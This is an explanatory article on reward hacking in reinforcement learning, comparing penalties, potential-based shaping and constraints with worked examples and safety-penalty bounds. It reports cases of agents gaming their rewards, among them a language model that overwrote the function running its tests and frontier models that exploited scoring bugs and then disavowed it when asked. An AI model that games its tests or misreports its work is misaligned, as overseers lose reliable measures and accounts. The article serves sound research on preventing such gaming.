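# Negative rewards and constraints as ways to prevent reward hacking

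## What are reward hacking, penalties and constraints?

Reward hacking occurs when an artificial agent earns a high reward through a flaw in the reward or the environment, without achieving what the designer intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Designers have two closely related tools for preventing it. A penalty subtracts reward whenever the agent does the unwanted thing. A constraint leaves the reward unchanged and rules out any agent that does the unwanted thing more often than a stated limit. Both can produce the same behaviour on a simple task, but the designer needs different knowledge to set each one up.

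### Reinforcement learning and the proxy reward

At each step of a task, the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The standard model of this process is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of reaching each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.60. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Training pushes the agent towards such a policy, but an agent that uses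 neural networks isn't guaranteed to reach one.

Designers usually train an agent on a proxy, such as a sensor reading or a test score, because the true reward, which captures what they care about, is too hard to write down or measure. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′), so that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Nearly every proxy meets this condition. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including randomized ones,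 two rewards are unhackable only when one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. The practical question is therefore whether training leads the agent to the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a boat race played on a small text grid. The agent earned a proxy reward each time it crossed an arrow tile in the racing direction. A hidden true reward, which the agent never received, measured real progress around the track. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the proxy reward settled at about 22 while the true reward ended near 0, compared with up to about 50 for completing laps. Before training, the same models scored near the floor and showed no such gap, so the training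 produced it. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps without any training on the task and averaged 24 on the proxy reward and 48 on the true reward. Stepping back and forth therefore earned almost as much proxy reward as racing, and the trained models found it first.

Larger models also hack rewards in less artificial settings. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code, but disavowed such strategies when asked about them.

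### A toy task

A simplified version of the boat race can be solved by hand. It has one state, A, where the agent can either finish, which earns 10 and ends the episode, or circle, which earns 1 and returns it to A. The designer wants the agent to finish and added the reward of 1 to encourage it to keep moving. The true reward is 10 for finishing and 0 for circling.

Let γ = 0.95. Finishing at once is worth 10. Circling for ever is worth

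1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20,

so the optimal policy never finishes. Policies in between do not change the picture. An agent that makes n laps and then finishes has a return of 20 − 10γⁿ, which is 10 for no laps, 10.5 for one lap, and closer to 20 with every lap after that. Its true return is 10γⁿ. Whatever an extra lap adds to the proxy return it takes off the true one.

The result depends on the discount factor γ. Circling forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which exceeds 10 only when γ is above 0.9, so a lap bonus that is harmless at γ = 0.85 leads to reward hacking at γ = 0.95.

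If the designer rewards only the first lap, the agent no longer circles for ever but still takes the detour, because one lap followed by finishing is worth 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5, compared with 10 for finishing directly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that, in rewards written by language models, a one-time bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which trajectories score best, while bonuses at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

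### Reward shaping and its failures

Reward shaping means adding reward to guide an agent towards a goal. It speeds up learning when the main reward comes late or rarely, but it has often produced unintended behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a boat in the video game CoastRunners, where the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing and turned in a wide circle to hit them repeatedly. It scored on average 20 percent more than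 human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some of the accidents known by then to the form of the added reward and worked out which form avoids them. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and adds to each move from s to a next state s′ the reward

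F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. An agent generally gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential, and loses that gain if it returns. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives an example with four states in a row leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the agent can gain 1 per round trip indefinitely. If the designer instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2 but a step back loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before shaping.

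The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so after T steps only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the end term, γ^TΦ(s_T), vanishes if the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end or, in a task without end, if the potential is bounded and γ is below 1. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any additive reward of another form may change which policy is optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

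### Why shaping cannot stop the hack

In the toy task, suppose the potential is Φ(A) in state A and 0 at the end of the episode. Finishing now earns 10 − Φ(A). A lap earns 1 + 0.95Φ(A) − Φ(A), or 1 − 0.05Φ(A), and circling forever is worth twenty times as much, or 20 − Φ(A). The potential therefore lowers the value of both finishing and circling forever by Φ(A).

| Φ(A) | Finishing at once | Reward for one lap | Circling for ever | Lead of circling |
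|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 18 | 1.4 | 28 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 12 | −2 | 0.4 | 8 | 10 |
| 40 | −30 | −1 | −20 | 10 |

With a potential of 40, the agent loses reward on every lap but still circles, because finishing has become even worse. Making the reward for an unwanted action negative does not prevent that action if the same change also lowers the reward for the alternative.

Shaping can make finishing beat circling here only if the designer breaks its rules. If the designer forgets to set the potential to 0 at the end of the episode and leaves it at 11, finishing gains an extra 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, which gives it a higher return than circling. But the added reward is then no longer neutral, because it amounts to a larger reward for finishing. The same mistake in another task could just as easily favour the wrong policy.

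Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers on automated driving they reviewed. They call shaping "safe" when it is guaranteed not to harm learning, for example by a guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same. They advise designers who shape rewards to draw on the research into such methods. The advice is sound for a designer whose underlying reward is right and who wants the agent to learn it faster. In the cases considered here, the underlying reward is wrong and the hack is the optimal policy under it. A method that preserves optimal policies would preserve the hack, so any remedy that works through the reward has to change which policy is optimal.

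An experiment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) supports this. A simulated cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts dirt delivered to a bin. The robot can pick dirt up and carry it to the bin, or it can put a rug over it, a single action that makes the sensor count the cell as clean. Osei added potential-based shaping that rewarded the robot for moving towards dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin. After 500 episodes the robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none, scoring 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy reward and 0 on the true reward. Osei had chosen this form of shaping to avoid adding a second mismatch between the proxy and true rewards,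 but it could not correct the existing one.

### A penalty on the lap

A state, or a state and action together, is bad if the designer wants the agent to avoid it. In the toy task, the bad state is A together with the action of circling. If the designer subtracts a penalty p from the reward for each lap and leaves the reward for finishing unchanged, circling forever is worth 20(1 − p), which is less than 10 when p exceeds 0.5. With a penalty of 0.6, the agent still gains 0.4 on every lap, but circling forever is worth 8 and finishing immediately is worth 10. The reward at the bad state need not be negative, only low enough that the agent does better elsewhere. Circling for some number of laps before finishing is also worse than finishing immediately, since its return is between 8 and 10.

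Shaping with a potential of 12 in state A also takes exactly 0.6 off the reward for each lap, but it doesn't prevent the hack because it takes 12 off the reward for finishing as well. The penalty works because it makes laps less rewarding relative to finishing.

If γ is 0.99, circling forever is worth 100(1 − p), so the penalty must exceed 0.9. A designer who had chosen a penalty of 0.6 and then raised the discount factor, perhaps to help the agent plan further ahead, would see the agent circle again, for a return of 40 instead of 10. In this task the threshold is 1 − 10(1 − γ), which approaches 1, the full reward for a lap, as γ approaches 1. A penalty above 1 is enough here at any discount factor, because every lap then loses reward and finishing still earns 10. Other tasks need their own bounds, which depend on what the agent can earn after it leaves the bad state.

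Osei penalised the cleaning robot 2.0 for covering dirt and 2.0 for ending the episode with dirt picked up but not delivered. Each of these tricks gains 1 on the sensor, so with the penalty each loses 1 overall. The robot stopped using rugs and delivered two of the four units of dirt, with the same sensor score of 23 as before. It still used the second trick, ending its episode with one undelivered unit. The penalty was only partly responsible for the improvement, because Osei also filled half of every training batch with demonstrations of honest cleaning and trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. In an earlier version, the demonstrations dropped out of the robot's memory partway through training, and its true performance then fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot. A penalty can make the honest policy optimal without making it easy to find. Covering dirt takes one action, whereas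 delivering it takes a long chain of correct actions that a robot exploring at random rarely completes.

### The same wish as a constraint

A designer who wants no laps can also say so directly, without putting a price on them. The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP with one or more cost functions alongside the reward. Each cost function Cₖ counts some behaviour to be limited, and each has a constraint level dₖ, the most expected cost that the designer will accept. In the notation of Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the task is to find

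π* = arg max J_R(π) subject to J_Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, K,

where J_R is the expected return and J_Cₖ the expected discounted sum of cost k. Policies that meet all the constraints are feasible, and an optimal policy is the best of these.

For the toy task, let C be 1 for a lap and 0 for finishing, and set d = 0. The only feasible policy is to finish at once, which earns 10. This remains true if γ rises to 0.99 or if a lap earns 5 instead of 1. A penalty would need revising each time; with laps at 5 and γ back at 0.95, it would have to exceed 4.5. The constraint doesn't need revising because the designer has stated how much circling is acceptable and never had to weigh circling against finishing. An algorithm still has to find the feasible policy, and most do so by adjusting a weight on C during training.

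Penalties and constraints also differ when the level d is above zero. Suppose the original rewards apply, with γ = 0.95, and the designer tolerates an expected discounted total of one lap (d = 1). Among policies that follow the same rule on every visit to A, the best one circles with a probability of about 0.51 and otherwise finishes, for a return of 10.5. No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. With a penalty below 0.5 the agent circles forever, above 0.5 it finishes at once, and at exactly 0.5 every policy is equally good. Roy and colleagues note that optimal policies in a CMDP may need randomness, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without it.

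### What a penalty requires

In practice, a designer needs three things to write a penalty that stops a hack, and may lack any of them. Penalties look easy in the toy task because the designer can see all of it.

The designer must list the bad states. This is feasible on the cleaning grid because dirt can vanish from the sensor in only three ways: the robot delivers it, covers it, or carries it about until time runs out. Osei could penalise the last two and prove that the list was complete. Most tasks do not allow such a list. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the block over. A designer can forbid flipping once someone has seen it, but could hardly do so before. Some hacks exploit assumptions that the designer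 did not know they had made. For example, a simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed.

Someone or something must also recognise the bad states during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding task in which a language model earned 3.0 for a program that passed its tests and 0.5 for one that merely compiled. On the harder set of problems, the model learned in every unmonitored run to overwrite the function that ran the tests. Although this hack is easy to describe, penalising it requires a detector, which is a program or a second model that judges whether each answer cheats. Wong and colleagues subtracted reward whenever such a detector flagged an answer, but most runs still ended in hacking.

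Finally, the designer must put a value on the bad states relative to everything else the agent could do. Roy and colleagues describe the usual dilemma, in which the agent ignores the requirement if the penalty is too small and neglects the main task if it is too large. The 0.5 figure in the toy task came from the reward for a lap, the reward for finishing and the discount factor, all known in advance. In a real task the designer can usually look up the discount factor, but it is much harder to know what honest behaviour would earn before some agent has learned to behave honestly.

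## When does a negative reward keep an agent out of a bad state?

In the toy task, a penalty of just over 0.5 per lap stops the agent from circling. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that a finite penalty is also enough in a much wider class of tasks, where the agent must never enter a given set of failure states. The paper gives a formula for a penalty that is certain to work. This penalty can be thousands of times the highest reward for a single step, mainly because failure may become unavoidable long before the agent receives the penalty.

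### The point of no return

Designers of control tasks can often name the failure states easily, such as a robot having fallen over or a car having hit someone. But an agent can also be in a state where it hasn't failed yet and no action will prevent failure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such a state irrecoverable and give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop in time, even if the agent brakes at once.

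Massiani and colleagues describe the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. An agent that leaves the kernel will fail within a finite time, whatever it does next. The penalty therefore has to influence the agent's last decision inside the kernel, even though the agent may not receive it until many steps later.

A delayed penalty can also fail to prevent reward hacking. If Osei's cleaning robot picks up dirt with too few steps left to reach the bin, it can no longer deliver the dirt, but it receives the penalty of 2.0 for undelivered dirt only at the end of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 received 14 steps later counts for less than the 1 gained on the sensor, so a robot that discounts at that rate would still gain from the trick.

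### How large the penalty must be

The value of a state is the highest return that the agent can expect from there. Massiani and colleagues start from a sufficient condition: every step that ends outside the viability kernel must be worth less than every step that ends inside it. Let V_p be the value of a state when failing costs p, and V its value to an agent that must behave safely. In discrete time, the condition is

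R_leave + γ × (highest V_p outside the kernel) < R_stay + γ × (lowest V inside the kernel),

where R_leave is the highest reward for any step that ends outside the kernel and R_stay is the lowest reward for any step that ends inside it. When this holds, an agent that left the kernel would have earned more by staying, so no optimal policy leaves.

Raising p lowers the left side without limit. Suppose an agent outside the kernel can put off failure for at most T steps. Up to and including the step on which it fails, it collects at most T + 1 rewards of R_out, the highest reward available outside. It also has to pay p, which counts for at least γ^T × p. The right side doesn't move, because an agent that behaves safely never pays. At some finite penalty the left side must therefore drop below the right, and solving for p gives the threshold

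p* = [ R_out × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T,

where V_min is the lowest V of any state inside the kernel. For every penalty above p*, an agent that starts inside the kernel and follows an optimal policy of the penalised task also has an optimal policy of the constrained task, in which no failures are allowed. A still larger penalty changes nothing for an agent that finds the optimum, since it never pays.

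The first term in the bracket is the reward an agent can collect between leaving the kernel and failing. The second is the most extra reward it can get from a step that leaves the kernel, compared with a step that stays inside. V_min is the lowest value of safe behaviour from any state in the kernel. A positive V_min lowers the threshold, because the agent gives up at least that much by failing. Dividing by γ^T compensates for the discounting of the delayed penalty.

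Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the worst safe value is 0. If failure is immediate, T is 0 and p* is 1 + 1/0.9, or about 2.1. If the agent can delay failure for 10 steps, the first term rises to 6.86 and the second stays at 1.11, so p* is (6.86 + 1.11)/0.9¹⁰, or about 22.9.

| Most steps between leaving the kernel and failing | p* at γ = 0.9 | p* at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
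| 0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 22.9 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2,147 | 68 |

The largest figure is due mostly to discounting, not to the reward the agent collects before failing. With γ at 0.9 and a delay of 50 steps, the bracket comes to only about 11, but the agent discounts the penalty to about half a percent of its size. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earlier of two doomed states when one leads to the other. A designer who could penalise the agent and end the episode as soon as it left the kernel would need a penalty of only 2.1, however slowly the failure would have unfolded. But designers rarely know accurately where the kernel ends.

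The threshold also depends on the worst safe value, V_min. If every safe step gave a reward of at least 0.5, V_min would be at least 5, and the 22.9 in the table would fall to 6.9. If the designer instead subtracted 1 from every reward, perhaps to encourage the agent to hurry, the rewards would range from −1 to 0 and the threshold would rise to 31.9. The penalty would have to be larger because failing would let the agent escape further negative rewards.

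A higher discount factor called for a larger penalty in the toy task but calls for a smaller one in the table. A far-sighted agent gives more weight to a delayed penalty, but also to what it could gain by misbehaving or lose by behaving well. Both effects appear in an example solved by Massiani and colleagues. A robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per second until it reaches the far end, which takes up to five seconds. If it drops off the near edge, it receives +1 per second during a one-second fall, and then it breaks. Without discounting, the penalty for breaking would have to exceed 6, because the robot receives −5 for walking the length of the shelf and +1 for falling. They discount with a time constant τ, the time in which the weight of a reward falls to 37 percent. The penalty must then exceed 59 when τ is 0.2 seconds and 4.2 when τ is 1.5 seconds. As τ grows further, this threshold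 rises back towards 6.

In the shelf example, p* is the lowest penalty that works. In general, it is only an upper bound on that penalty, because the condition compares the best doomed state with the worst safe state, even if the agent never has to choose between them.

The penalty needed to prevent failure can depend heavily on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, using a discount factor of 0.6. When the satellite received a reward of 1 for resting at its equilibrium point and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When it received 1 for being close to the right distance, at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward while passing through the target zone too fast to recover. A third version deducted reward for high speed and thruster use. It required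 a penalty of 136, because a satellite that could still avoid failure had to incur those deductions to do so. Both of the denser rewards look like harmless guidance, but neither has the potential-based form described earlier.

### A penalty on every step after failure

Thomas and colleagues derive a simpler bound by assuming that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C on every step from then on. In training, they assign the state a value of −C/(1 − γ) instead of simulating those steps.

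Suppose an agent takes an unsafe action and reaches the unsafe state H steps later. It earns at most r_max on each of those H steps and −C on every step afterwards. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min on every step. Comparing the two discounted sums gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

To compute the bound, the designer needs only the range of rewards, the discount factor and the delay. The worst safe value isn't needed because the bound assumes that safe behaviour might earn r_min forever. Thomas and colleagues start counting at the first irrecoverable state, one step after the unsafe action, so under their definition the exponent should be one larger than the one they print.

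With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the three delays in the table correspond to H = 1, 11 and 51, and C must exceed 0.11, 2.2 and 215. These figures are much lower than the values of p*, but the agent receives the penalty C at every step for ever, which at this discount factor adds up to ten times a single penalty of C. Converted to single penalties, the figures are 1.1, 21.9 and 2,146, each exactly 1 below the corresponding p*. The difference is one extra reward that Massiani and colleagues let the agent collect in the failure state, so the two results agree.

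In experiments with four simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues set γ to 0.99, let the agent look 10 steps ahead using a learned model, and recomputed C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. At that discount factor, the delay weakens the penalty only slightly. For rewards between 0 and 1, C is 0.11 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6. During training, the robots fell or landed on their heads less often than with the same algorithm and no penalty.

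### When chance plays a part

Both proofs assume that each action has only one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, even an agent that behaves as safely as possible may end up in the bad state, so raising the penalty also lowers the value of safe behaviour. Potential-based shaping failed in the toy task for a similar reason, because it lowered the value of finishing and of circling by the same amount. A penalty can still work when outcomes are random, but only if safe behaviour is less likely to lead to the bad state than unsafe behaviour is.

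Thomas and colleagues sketch how to extend their bound to tasks with random outcomes. Call an action safe if the agent can follow it with behaviour that keeps the risk of ever failing below δ, and suppose that any other action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their argument gives a sufficient penalty C only if qγ^H exceeds δ, where γ is the discount factor. This is possible if no action has an intermediate risk, although they remark that q cannot exceed δ, which would mean that no penalty meets the condition. For example, suppose safe actions carry a risk of less than 1 percent and all others lead to failure within 10 steps at least half the time. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C must exceed 1.24, more than ten times the bound when outcomes are certain.

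### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks with random outcomes that end in either a safe goal or an unsafe one. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty on unsafe goals that makes the optimal policies safe, whatever the task's other rewards. A safe policy here is one with the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe goal, which may not be zero. In the paper's motivating example, a chain-walk where an agent moves along a row of states, the agent learned the optimal policy under a range of penalties. Small penalties could leave it with a policy that often failed, while large ones could slow its learning.

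Two properties of the environment bound the Minmax penalty. The diameter D is the longest time, on average, that an agent can take to reach any goal, among policies that are certain to reach one. The controllability, written κ here, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. The bound is easiest to derive if κ is the smallest difference in that chance, other than zero, that a change of policy can make. Compare the safest policy with a riskier one. If the range of rewards includes 0, the riskier policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D from the other rewards, because neither policy lasts longer than D steps on average. It also fails more often, by at least κ. A penalty above

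(r_max − r_min) × D / κ

therefore costs it more than it can gain.

Suppose an agent can reach a goal by a short route of 2 steps or a long route of 10. The short route has a 10 percent chance of ending in lava, and the long route is safe. Rewards lie between −1 and 0 and there is no discounting. D is 10 and κ is 0.1, so the bound is 100. If each step has a reward of −1 and lava has a penalty of p, the expected return is −2 − 0.1p for the short route and −10 for the long one, so the agent takes the long route once p exceeds 80. If the long route also had a 9 percent chance of ending in lava, the difference in risk would be only 1 percentage point and the threshold would rise to 800.

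A penalty smaller than this bound can still keep the optimal policy safe, although an early version of the theorem claimed that it never does, whatever the task rewards. In the example of the two routes, when the long route is free of risk and every step has a reward of −1, a penalty of 90 is enough, even though the bound is 100. If every step has a reward of 0, any positive penalty is enough. The early claim does hold for the worst choice of rewards. If each step has a reward of 0 on the short route and −1 on the long route, the agent takes the short route at any penalty below 100. In the 2024 version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead give a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty. They also show that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every environment is unlikely to exist.

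*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the group's method, which uses a much simpler rule than before. The agent tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated, and whenever it makes an unsafe transition, it receives a penalty equal to the difference between them. Otherwise it learns as usual. The rule works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no setting for the designer to tune. Agents trained this way learned safe policies in high-dimensional control tasks.

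The difference in values measures what the agent stands to gain or lose from the other rewards, but the rule doesn't separately correct for failures that happen only occasionally. In the two-route task with a reward of −1 per step, accurate state values would range from about −9 to 0, so the penalty would be about 9, well short of the 80 needed. If the short route ended in lava every time, the threshold would be 8 and the rule would be sufficient. During training, a fall into the lava can push some estimates far below their accurate values and so raise the next penalty. The rule may therefore work better in practice than this calculation suggests, but it doesn't guarantee that the penalty reaches 80.

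### When the bad state is a hack

In these results, the agent stops earning task reward once it has failed. With a hack, the agent may start earning reward only once it enters the bad state, and may keep earning it for as long as it stays there. If the designer of the toy task penalises only the first lap, circling forever is worth 20 − p, where p is the penalty. To prevent circling, p must then exceed 10, compared with 0.5 when every lap is penalised. At a discount factor of 0.99, these thresholds are 90 and 0.9.

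Massiani and colleagues say that their theorem extends to failures that don't end the task, provided that the threshold also covers what the agent can earn afterwards. They leave the derivation to the reader, but a simple version replaces the first term of the formula with r_max/(1 − γ), the most that any agent could earn by continuing forever. For rewards between 0 and 1, a worst safe value of 0 and immediate failure, this raises the threshold for a one-time penalty from 2.1 to 11 at γ = 0.9, and from 2.0 to 101 at γ = 0.99. If a hack keeps earning reward, the designer therefore needs to estimate all the reward it could earn over time.

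Penalizing the agent on every step of the hack avoids most of this increase. Ending the episode the first time the agent hacks can work even better. If the first lap ended the toy task, the agent would earn 1 for the lap instead of 10 for finishing, so the designer wouldn't need a penalty. But ending the episode can backfire when doing the task as intended earns negative rewards, because the agent may hack in order to end the episode, just as the robot on the shelf can avoid further negative rewards by falling.

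The thresholds also depend on the highest possible reward, which must be the most the agent can obtain by any means, including through the flaw. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the highest reward was 3.0, given for passing the tests. The model gains at most 2.5 by cheating instead of submitting an honest program that merely compiles, so a penalty above 2.5 would make cheating the worse choice, provided that every cheating answer received the penalty. METR's examples of impossibly high scores show the risk of basing the maximum on honest results. If an agent can write an arbitrary number into its own score, no finite penalty is certain to be enough until the designer limits how much the score can add to the reward.

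A penalty on one hack also doesn't deter the agent from a hack the designer hasn't listed. Suppose the toy task contained a second loop that gave a reward of 0.9 per lap, so that going round it for ever would be worth 18. If the designer penalised only the original loop, the agent would switch to the second one once the penalty exceeded 0.1 per lap. Raising that penalty further would not make the agent finish, because the second loop is worth 18 and finishing is worth only 10.

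For a penalty to work, the agent must also have a safe alternative. If there is no state from which the agent can be certain of avoiding failure, Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to distort its behaviour, and they suggest limiting the probability of failure instead. Their result that penalties and constraints are equivalent applies only when the designer tolerates no failures.

The proofs concern optimal policies, and training may not find one. Massiani and colleagues say it is an open question whether a finite penalty still ensures safety when a neural network represents the policy or the values. One difficulty is that a network doesn't store the value of each state separately, so learning that a bad state is worth very little can also change its estimates for good states. When training misses the optimal policy, it matters how much better honest behaviour scores than dishonest behaviour,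 as well as whether it scores better. With a penalty of 0.6 per lap in the toy task, circling for ever is worth only 2 less than finishing, so an agent whose policy is 20 percent below the best could still be circling. A penalty of 2 per lap lowers the value of circling to −20 and widens the margin from 2 to 30.

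## How large should the penalty be when its exact value cannot be computed?

Designers rarely know every quantity in the formula for p* before training. Most therefore guess a penalty, train an agent, and adjust the penalty based on what the agent does. But they can reject many bad guesses without training by calculating the returns of a few imagined episodes.

### Comparing three outcomes

Knox and colleagues ask the designer to imagine a bad outcome A, a neutral outcome B that the agent can always get by declining to take a risk, and a good outcome C. Let G be the return of each. If G ranks the three correctly, there is some probability p at which a gamble between C and A is worth exactly as much as B:

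G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A).

This p is the indifference point. An agent that succeeds more often than p earns more reward on average by taking the risk than by declining it, so the reward favors taking the risk whenever the failure rate is below 1 − p. The designer can compare 1 − p with the failure rate people would accept.

One of the reward functions they examined was for a simulated car crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 if it collides and gains 1 if it gets across. A successful crossing takes about 20 steps and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1. A car that never moves runs out of time after 100 steps and returns −1. Crossing and waiting have the same expected return when the chance of crossing safely is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83, so crossing beats waiting even if nearly one crossing in six ends in a crash. On a route of about 20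 metres, that is a collision about every 110 metres.

The same equation can give a starting value for the penalty. If the penalty for a collision is c, the tolerated crash rate in this example is 1.8/(c + 0.9), where 1.8 is what the car gains by crossing instead of waiting. A designer who accepts one crash in 1,000 crossings needs a penalty of about 1,800. In any task, the gap in reward between the good and bad outcomes has to equal the gap between the good and neutral outcomes divided by the acceptable risk.

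When a hack carries no risk, it is enough to check the order of the returns. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing an episode that contains the unwanted behaviour with one changed only enough to remove it. In the toy task, finishing after one lap returns 10.5 and finishing at once returns 10, which exposes the hack. A penalty of 0.6 per lap lowers the return for finishing after one lap to 9.9, below the return for finishing at once.

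### What the driving rewards tolerated

Knox and colleagues applied these checks to nine published reward functions for automated driving. The bad outcome was a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway, the neutral outcome was a car that stays parked, and the good outcome was a completed drive. Seven of the nine gave the drive that crashed a higher return than the parked car. One of these seven subtracted 10 for a collision, but a car at the ideal speed earned 49 per second, so about a fifth of a second of driving offset the penalty.

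The other two were the intersection reward and one under which a crash about every kilometre was acceptable. The researchers roughly estimate that a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 crashes 2,000 times less often than that. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 to require driving as safe as the teenager's.

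These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. They also measure what a reward tolerates, and a trained agent may drive much better than that. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) gave simulated drivers 1 for reaching a goal and −0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. A car that collided once and still arrived earned 0.25, more than if it had stayed put. Yet in 10,000 unseen traffic scenarios, 99.8 percent of the cars reached their goals and only about 0.4 percent collided. The goals came from recordings of human drivers who had reached them in the time allowed, so a safe route nearly always existed. Even a small penalty makes colliding the worse choice when an agent can reach its goal safely,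 so the indifference point matters when every attempt carries some risk.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had picked weights, trained an agent and revised the weights until it drove satisfactorily. This practice is also common outside driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 92 percent of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way. Some researchers search more systematically, as Roy and colleagues did with a grid of penalty weights, but the best weight from such a search may still suit only the set-up in which it was tested.

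Booth and colleagues tested this on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty at random, and the designer wants it to be fed for as many steps as possible. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The rankings of these reward functions at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.07). One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and -1 otherwise. Agents trained on it were fed for about 94,000 steps in total at a discount factor of 0.8, and for about 13,000 at 0.99.

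They then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward function for the same task. Just over half submitted a reward function whose optimal policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid. Of the 22 participants whose reward functions could be checked for overfitting, 15 had discarded one that performed far better with some standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

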